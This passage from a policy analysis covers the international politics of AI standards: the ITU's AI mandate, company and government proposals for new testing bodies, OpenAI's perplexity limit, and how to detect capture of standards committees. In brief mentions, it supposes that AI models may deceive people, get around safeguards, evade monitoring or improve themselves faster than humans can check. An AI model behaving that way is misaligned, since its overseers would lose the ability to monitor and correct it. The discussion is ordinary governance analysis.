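Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022), submitted three weeks before the Bucharest conference, included a clause stating that the ITU's AI work "should remain within the mandate and core competencies of the Union". European governments sent their own proposal, and the conference merged the two.

The result, ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), kept the limit and moved it to the opening line of the conference's decisions. It directs the ITU to continue work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). The ITU should help networks support AI and use AI to make networks more efficient. The resolution notes that other organisations are writing standards and principles for AI, but it does not mention safety, ethics or governance.

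The limit to "ICTs" is loose because almost everything a chatbot does involves information and communication technology. By March 2026 the ITU counted more than 100 AI activities. One was a course on AI governance, launched in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries. In it, officials study ethics and law and draft five-year national plans for governing AI. The ITU also surveys national AI policies and helps run the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue.

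An American critic could fairly say that Resolution 214, which is about efficient networks, never called for a course on governance. The ITU answers that its members authorised the work through several ITU and UN resolutions. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution, for example, created the panel and the Dialogue. Rewriting Resolution 214 wouldn't repeal the General Assembly's resolution, so the ITU could end up with conflicting instructions from largely the same governments.

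The United States wanted a narrow role for the ITU before President Trump returned to office. In September 2024 it and two allies proposed a resolution for the ITU's standardization assembly, Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024). The draft directed study groups to work on AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs", including the security of networks that use AI. The title of a proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), *New Res (AI)*, refers instead to standards work to "ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in the same field. The proposal's lead contact was at China Telecom, with others in India, Malaysia and Iran. Both proposals stayed within telecommunications, but a safety test for a network's AI would fit the APT title much more naturally than the American one.

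### The proposal for Doha

The next Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha on 9 November 2026. In March the United States had proposed leaving the ITU's constitution and convention unchanged. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) argued that governments could change the organisation's direction through "more dynamic mechanisms". This approach makes tactical sense, because a constitutional amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the accredited delegations and later ratification, while a resolution needs neither.

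The American proposal on Resolution 214 arrived late. The ITU's document index, *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), shows that it posted the proposal on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened. A week after the posting, Anthony Rutkowski of the consultancy Netmagic Associates wrote in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that the United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

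The change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" looks like the least important part. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that US documents would now say "super intelligence". The same day, an official in the State Department bureau that deals with international organisations told staff to use the new term in all documents and positions, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The Doha wording was therefore probably just a new label for AI. It could still have caused trouble in a legal text, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government could have argued that a resolution on super intelligence didn't cover the ordinary software that manages a phone network.

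The reference to shared concerns is harder to trace. The 2022 resolution is mildly worded, and its closest language is two mentions of "opportunities and challenges".

The prohibition would have mattered most. It would presumably have ended the governance course and put the ITU's work for the Global Dialogue in doubt. Its effect on technical standards is less clear. A benchmark such as F.748.44 doesn't regulate anyone, but a regulator could use its scores, and a delegate could then object that the benchmark "supports" regulation. The same objection would apply to almost any useful safety test.

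The African Telecommunication Union, the European group CEPT, the Arab States and Australia each submitted a proposal on Resolution 214, and China, India and Viet Nam submitted one jointly. Rutkowski calls all five "modest". The filings also show how isolated the United States had become. It had worked with Canada in 2022 and with Canada and Australia in 2024, but in 2026 it filed alone.

### What the conference adopted

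The public record doesn't yet show whether the conference adopted any of the American changes. The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the revised resolutions. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU restricts the provisional version to authorised users. The ITU published the 2022 Final Acts, so the wording should become public eventually.

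*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the ITU's closing summary, which lists the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" among the agreed priorities. The summary also mentions support for international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help for developing countries to build skills.

| Text | Task for the ITU | Safety, ethics and governance |
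|---|---|---|
| Draft by Canada and the United States, 2022 | AI that helps networks, and networks that help AI | Credits other bodies with guidance on trustworthy AI |
| Resolution 214 as adopted, 2022 | Much the same | No mention |
| Draft by Australia, Canada and the United States, 2024 | Standards for AI in networks | Cites the UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| US proposal, 2026, as described in CircleID | No work supporting governance, regulation or ethics | Prohibited, apart from any safety work that falls outside those terms |
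| Closing summary, 2026, in Gibson | Secure use, standards and skills | Security only |

The summary uses the term "AI", which suggests that the new name wasn't adopted, though press officers may simply have used the familiar term. It doesn't mention governance or ethics, but that omission proves little because Resolution 214 of 2022 didn't mention them either. The references to security and standards are more informative. Resolution 214 gave the ITU no explicit instruction on either, so the conference may have widened the ITU's technical work on AI while leaving governance out. The summary could also combine several resolutions, and only the final text will show whether the conference adopted a prohibition.

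### The UN panel and the speech in New Delhi

The United States did not force a vote when the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it objected in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members. AP (2026) reported that only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while 117 states voted in favour, including American allies in Europe and Asia as well as China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Even if every other UN member had voted no, the United States would have needed 21 of the 117 to change sides to defeat the appointments.

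Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, said the panel went far beyond the UN's "mandate and competence" and that the organisation had no business dictating how countries govern AI. Lovelace also called the selection of its members opaque, and said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The panel's job is to assess research, so it can't dictate anything. Its 40 members include two Chinese experts and two Americans, which doesn't suggest Chinese control either. But it was reasonable to worry that its findings would affect political argument. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for more oversight of AI just after the panel published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that the brief warned of a slight but real chance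 of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Less than an hour after Guterres spoke, Trump told the same audience that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had already told the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*. He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety could make tyranny easier.

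The point about competition has some merit, since a large company can absorb the cost of a safety rule more easily than a start-up. But it doesn't apply well to the UN's Global Dialogue, which makes no rules, though Kratsios singled it out for maintaining an atmosphere of fear. Many developing countries had also just voted for the scientific panel, so they evidently didn't see the panel as a way to exclude them.

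The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had been less sweeping. It said that the UN, the ITU, the OECD and other bodies had produced burdensome proposals and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. It directed the State and Commerce departments to work within these bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. In the same month, however, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

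### What Washington wants instead

The administration prefers technical standards written mainly by companies, with help from government scientists. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help NIST secure American dominance of international AI standards. Companies can take CAISI's evaluation methods to ISO or IEEE.

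Standards bodies such as SC 42 are preferable for measurement for good reasons. They draw on engineers who build AI systems and know how those systems fail, and a voluntary standard is easier to revise than a treaty. The United States also has more influence there. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote on a draft and nobody else does, the United States needs only 12 allies to block it.

The US preference for SC 42 over the ITU doesn't exclude China, which has the same vote in SC 42 as the United States and sends many experts. Moving work there mostly reduces the influence of governments that have a vote in the ITU but few engineers to send to SC 42.

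Technical committees also can't settle every governance question. SC 42 could standardise a way to measure how accurately a camera identifies faces, but whether police should use the camera at a protest is a political decision. If no international body takes up such questions, each government will decide for itself, which is what Lovelace and Kratsios asked for.

US efforts to limit the role of the UN and the ITU are partly forum shopping. Lovelace gave the possible influence of rival governments as a reason for keeping authority away from international bodies, a motive officials rarely state so openly. The United States also led the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI, so it has used the UN when it expected a favourable result. But a general dislike of AI regulation would explain much of the same behaviour. If Washington accepted a demanding safety rule from a body that it and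 its allies controlled, that would suggest forum shopping rather than a general dislike of regulation.

### Whether others fill the gap

Critics usually object that American absence lets other countries, above all China, take the lead. The obvious example is the ITU's July summit, which senior American officials skipped. Similarly, if the ITU dropped its governance course, countries that wanted the training could ask China, which already supports ITU projects in developing countries.

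Defenders of American policy can reply that the United States hasn't left the ITU. In Doha, member states re-elected the American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The United States also won seats on the 48-member Council, which controls the budget, and on the 12-member board that interprets the radio rules. Alexander (2026), who formerly managed internet governance for the US government, notes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that China won seats on both too. But Alexander sees democracies leading the ITU, and Europe cooperating there with the Trump administration.

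These posts give Washington limited control. As secretary-general, Bogdan-Martin answers to the whole membership. In March, five weeks after Kratsios criticised the Global Dialogue, her office reported on the ITU's work for the Dialogue and said the ITU had asked for more money for AI. The Council seat is more useful for limiting the ITU because a government can oppose spending there every year, but it carries only one of 48 votes.

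A stronger reply is that no country can secure a favourable text on AI governance from a body that has no authority to write one. If the United States keeps the ITU's mandate narrow, it doesn't need to match the number of Chinese experts in every meeting. This depends on persuading other members, and the vote on the UN panel shows that such efforts can fail badly. Huawei's New IP proposal failed in the ITU after its opponents argued against it, which favours taking part, even for a government that wants the ITU to do less. Governments that want international rules on AI can also found a new body without American consent, and limits on the ITU's mandate would not apply to it.

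## New bodies proposed by AI companies and governments

The founder of a new body writes its rules on membership and voting, which no company or government can do alone at ISO or the ITU. The company with the cyberattack test has no vote in SC 42 and would have one among many under IEEE's entity method. In a body of its own, it could give itself a permanent seat on the board. But a new body has no reputation, so its approval means little until it has rejected something or persuaded a government to rely on it. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal would expect actors to try creating a new body last, because it takes the most effort, but the leading AI companies tried it in 2026.

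### A self-regulator for AI developers

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported on 14 July that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wanted a new American standards body running within months. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them.

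FINRA's power comes from federal law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it, so a broker who dislikes a rule can't simply leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) discusses reported plans for the SEC to oversee the AI body too.

In the process Hassabis describes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a model that scored above certain benchmark thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily share models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for attempts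 to deceive people or get around their safeguards.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever the developer was based. Enforcing this requirement would need the government's help, because a private body can't bar foreign companies from a market.

Frontier labs would help write the first tests, which would later become compulsory. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. But by then the labs would have influenced what the body measures and what it considers a good result.

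Most of the money would come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and well-paid specialists. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, and Axios reported that independent members would hold a majority. On an 11-seat board with six independents, five industry members voting together would need only one independent vote to win, so who appoints the independents could matter as much as how many there are.

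According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with Hassabis that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that the United States should set the terms for a body with international reach. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials were reviewing a plan on the FINRA model three days after Hassabis published his.

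On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

By the end of the month, the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays The Information's account that they did so after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying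 outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided.

Without a law behind it, the body would resemble FINRA much less than the companies' comparison suggests. It could write penalties into a membership contract, but a developer that expected to fail a test could resign and release its model anyway. Customers might punish that developer, especially if the other members had passed. The threat of losing customers is weaker for a company that gives its models away or uses them only in its own laboratories.

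### Cohere's objection

Before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

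The proposal in Hassabis's essay, published two months earlier, would exempt models below the frontier thresholds, so a smaller developer might face no tests. Any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a capable enough model. The companies' later plan may not keep these terms.

Even on those terms, Gomez has a point. Hassabis expects the Frontier Lab label to carry "significant prestige", which would help its holders sell to cautious customers. A hospital choosing a chatbot may prefer a company approved by a safety body to an exempt company that the body never examined, although the exempt company's model could well be less dangerous. A smaller developer that did catch up would also face tests that its largest competitors had helped to design.

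"Cartel" is still too strong a word for what the companies have announced. A cartel restricts supply or fixes prices for its members' benefit, while a common test for dangerous behaviour could benefit everyone. The word would fit better if the body delayed competitors' releases without good evidence of danger. Hassabis's version would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. That might be wise, but competitors who agree to limit their output usually face antitrust risk. A federal overseer would have made the agreement easier to defend.

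### Washington's alternatives

In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

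That deadline could weaken the companies' body before it opens. If the body launches in early 2027, developers will already have chosen their auditors, and the body will have to decide whether to certify firms its founders are paying.

Congress could replace the voluntary arrangements. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

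| Bill | Who tests | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

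The first two bills would leave a role for the companies' body. If Congress relied on private testers and accepted the body's certification of them, the body's founders would have helped choose who decides whether their models are safe. The SAFE AI Act would leave the body a much smaller role, because government employees would do the testing. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and in early December it had only one Republican backer.

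### OpenAI's proposed standards on self-improvement

Stan reports that in September OpenAI also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. This subject is much narrower than AI safety, covering only models that do much of the work of building their successors. Such models could make AI advance faster than people can check it.

A standard on self-improvement would need a way to measure how much of the development work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers one, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access its internal risk teams have.

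These measures describe what is happening in a company but set no limit, and a committee would have to define them carefully. If AI writes 9,000 of a project's 10,000 lines of code but chooses only two of its ten experiments, it has done 90% of the work measured by code and 20% measured by experiments chosen. A company could stay under a limit on either measure by changing which tasks it gives to AI, even if its research went just as fast.

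### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic have argued over a yardstick for frontier models entirely on their own websites. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity on 22 November, in his role as OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text: a perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

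$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower $L$ means better predictions.

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

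On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the political case for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman has linked the idea to the companies' promise under the White House accord to establish safety standards.

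Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code, which can make it far more capable without changing the measured loss.

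oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article, including scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable model in the table. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same problem, since their losses are almost identical but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

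Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains a model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Comparing companies is even harder because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the negated sum in the formula is 1,000 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses are 0.80 and 0.67. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

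A careless version of the limit would therefore favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose perplexity for this reason, and publishing its figures told competitors a good deal about its progress. Perplexity also has an advantage over the AI Act's computing threshold, because a model's perplexity falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a comment in which an employee of the evaluation group METR made this point.

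OpenAI's data partly support both sides. thezvi notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later training, as Kaplan would expect. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has fallen quickly again, which makes it a more useful warning than it would have been in 2024. But OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement may explain part of the curve's shape.

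Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and plans to share data with OpenAI. The two companies exchanged detailed proposals in 12 days, whereas ISO allows 12 weeks for a single enquiry vote. But no one else had a vote, and neither company can hold the other to a limit.

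### New initiatives by governments

The network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing governments have to their own testing body. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. It admits members by agreement, and China wasn't among the founders.

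In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A later exercise covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information. Such exercises can show whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same test, which a standards committee would want to know before adopting the test. But the network can't make a developer submit a model or act on a bad score.

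In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it will also work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but doesn't intend to impose requirements. The companies that help write these practices could bring them to SC 42 or CEN and CENELEC with a government institute's support, which would give the practices a considerable advantage over a text the companies wrote alone.

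China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be much broader. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. China wants it to coordinate countries' development plans, governance rules and technical standards, with a focus on developing countries. As host and founder, China would have advantages it lacks in ISO, where it has one vote and others wrote the rules. A treaty could bind the states that joined, but the organisation's texts would have little influence elsewhere if the main AI-producing countries stayed out.

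The ITU, a UN agency with almost universal membership, hosts another initiative, the AI for Good Global Commission. The commission's conclusions would still have to go through an ITU study group to become ITU Recommendations.

Britain plans to use an existing forum, the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and works by consensus. The presidency lets Britain set the agenda, but the United States or China could insist on weaker wording or refuse to sign.

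Britain has also hosted an agreement between companies, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that accepted them in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the text, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies could accept the principles without a vote by any standards body or legislature.

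| Initiative | Who may join | Who decides | What it would define | Could it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Founded by three companies; wider membership unsettled | A board, in Hassabis's version | Tests before release, incident reports, auditors' qualifications | Members, by contract; others only through a law |
| Institutes' network | Governments the members accept | Members, by agreement | Methods of testing | No |
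| World AI Cooperation Organization | States | Member states | Governance rules and technical standards | Members, if a treaty says so |
| Manchester Compact | Governments, through the G20 | G20 members, by consensus | Principles of human control and disclosure | Only if states write it into law |

### The Security Council meeting

Both companies and governments appealed to the UN in September. Stan reports that the EU and 21 governments issued a joint statement on 22 September asking for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards for frontier models. These requests are compatible, but oversight requires someone with authority over developers, while a standard can be voluntary.

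The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose an AI rule on every member state, because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions. A binding resolution would need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, a permanent member, rejects global governance of AI, so the Council is unlikely to pass such a resolution. Altman could ask the Council for standards, but a company can't vote there or submit a draft resolution.

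## How to detect capture by one bloc

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American AI laboratories of forming a "cartel" before their standards body had opened. Campaigners make a similar accusation against technology companies in JTC 21, and American officials make it against China in the ITU. Such accusations often rest on a count of participants, which is weak evidence because a bloc can fill a committee and still lose the argument.

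Capture means that one bloc controls a body's process and moves the body's texts toward the bloc's interests and away from what the wider membership would otherwise accept. The last condition is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the text that members would have agreed on without the bloc.

Suppose SC 42's draft of the company's cyberattack test lets a model give usable help in at most 1% of trials, and several AI developers want to raise the limit to 5%. They send ten engineers to every meeting. The engineers show that graders disagree on 3% of the answers, so a 1% limit would partly measure disagreement among graders. If the other members check these figures and change their minds, the developers have persuaded them.

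But suppose the convenor, who runs the working group and works for one of the developers, closes the discussion before anyone can check. Most countries stay quiet because they have no specialist to send. The committee publishes the same 5% limit after meetings with the same attendance, but this time the result may well be capture.

### Attendance and posts

Attendance figures need a baseline. If one country's companies build 40% of the world's advanced models, we would expect them to supply well over 5% of the engineers who write tests for those models.

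Posts matter more, because chairs, convenors, editors and secretariats affect what everyone else discusses. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of each bloc's share $s_i$:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2.$$

If ten editors split 6, 2, 1 and 1 among four blocs, then

$$H=0.6^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=0.42.$$

Dividing 1 by this number gives about 2.4, so the posts are as concentrated as if 2.4 blocs of equal size shared them.

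A bloc could fairly often get six of a body's ten editor posts by chance, without controlling the body. If the largest bloc supplies 40% of the qualified candidates and the body picks editors at random, the bloc gets at least six posts about 17% of the time. If it supplies only 20%, the chance falls to 0.6%, and such a result would call for an explanation.

The index also depends on how the observer draws the blocs. If the six editors work for three rival companies, two at each, and the observer counts each company as a separate bloc, $H$ falls to 0.18, equivalent to 5.6 equal blocs. SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, is hard to classify. He is American, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) described the committee's chair as a vice president of Huawei's research arm. His post would count as American by nationality but Chinese by employer.

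### Votes and comments

If a draft fails when more than a quarter of the votes are negative, a bloc with 11 of 40 votes can stop it. An observer who looks only at published standards will miss this kind of power, because it mainly keeps standards from being published.

Members of a bloc should vote alike, but so will unaligned members of a committee that approves nearly everything. If two countries each vote yes 95% of the time for unrelated reasons, they will agree on about 90% of ballots. Only contested ballots help reveal a bloc, and a committee may have just a few of those in a decade.

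Comments on drafts give more data. Suppose a committee accepts 60 of a bloc's 100 comments and 60 of the 200 from everyone else. The bloc's success rate is 60%, twice the others' 30%, but this proves nothing until the observer has controlled for the quality and type of the comments. The following breakdown would produce exactly those totals:

| | Bloc | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to wording, accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
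| Changes to the test itself, accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All comments, accepted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The committee treated both groups identically. The bloc did better overall because it mostly sent in easy corrections.

Equal rates don't rule out capture either. If one of the bloc's four successful changes raised the permitted failure rate from 1% to 5%, it probably mattered more than all 84 corrections to wording. An observer therefore has to read the comments as well as count them.

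### Tracing a text to its origin

The strongest evidence usually comes from the draft's text. An observer can compare it with each bloc's earlier national standards and company policies, looking for distinctive details. China's generative AI standard, for example, requires at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks. If an SC 42 draft had the same numbers, coincidence would be unlikely. Ordinary phrases are less useful because blocs often borrow from a common source. The EU and NIST both took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, so matching definitions wouldn't show that either had copied the other.

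A passage's origin shows who wrote it first, but everyone else may have liked it too. The observer should then check which passages survived objection. Suppose a draft has 40 requirements, 16 of them from one bloc's national standard. Other members object to 12 of those 16, and nine of those 12 (75%) survive unchanged. They also object to 12 of the remaining 24, and only four of those 12 (33%) survive. Unlike the other measures, these objections are evidence of what the wider membership wanted. The committee may still have had good reasons for rejecting them, so the observer needs its written replies.

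A company that already has an internal policy can get its wording into a draft early. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and that those with a policy ready "can set the frame".

### The count of JTC 21's members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one from LinkedIn and other online sources, counting people who said they belonged or whom others described as involved. It found 143 people. Corporations employed 54 and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate group worked for American companies, including four people at Microsoft and four at IBM. Four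 worked for Huawei, the only Chinese company on the list.

The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved in JTC 21 at the time. If there were exactly 200, the group's count missed 57 of them. The share from corporations and consultancies, which the group put at 55%, would fall to 39% if none of those 57 belonged to that category and rise to about 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants sell their expertise, so they have more reason than civil servants to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn.

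A task group inside JTC 21 ran its own questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't see how many experts replied or who counted as independent.

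Much of the disagreement could come from how consultants are classified. In the sample of 143, corporations make up 38% if consultants are counted as independents, but business has a 55% majority if they are counted with industry. The right choice depends on who pays them, which neither source reports.

*Bias baked in* reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. It also reports that a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42, then became the editor of the corresponding work in JTC 21. But Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

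The outcome on quality management doesn't look like capture by the American companies. An expert in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 instead went through the text line by line and wrote EN 18286. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, which may have suited companies that preferred to have no European standard. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, but their suspicion isn't proof. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission also took an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. An observer who looked only for corporate capture would overlook this outside influence.

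### Who gets the leadership posts

The largest study of standards leadership concerns telecommunications. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021), Baron and Kanevskaia collected 310,685 attendance records from the IETF and from 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards. They identified 43,209 people, 1,286 of whom had chaired a group, and examined whether the bodies chose chairs for their experience or their employer.

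Large participants hold a disproportionate share of chairs, but this may partly reflect experience. Between 2014 and 2017, the 20 companies with the most participation supplied 52% of attendees at 3GPP but 82% of chairs. At the IETF the figures were 20% and 37%. Chairs were also far more experienced. At 3GPP they had attended an average of 113 meetings, compared with 57 for attendees generally.

Baron and Kanevskaia compared each new chair with others who had attended in the previous year, controlling for meetings attended, patents and other technical work. At 3GPP, the advantage of working for one of the five biggest participants (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) disappeared. At the IETF it remained, and in the fullest model it roughly doubled a person's odds of appointment relative to someone from the next 15 companies. This is surprising because people at the IETF are supposed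 to speak for themselves, while those at 3GPP openly represent their employers. The researchers also followed people who changed employers, including through mergers, and again found that joining one of the top five brought an advantage at the IETF.

The controls could hide some of the influence that an observer of capture wants to find. A person attends 113 meetings because an employer pays for the travel, so part of the "experience" effect is an effect of the employer's money. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that they can't separate the two, but they argue that people keep their experience and reputation when they move to another company. Their data don't cover ISO, the IEC or any AI committee, and their study examines who became a chair, not what the chairs did. Qualcomm and Intel were among the sponsors of the research centre.

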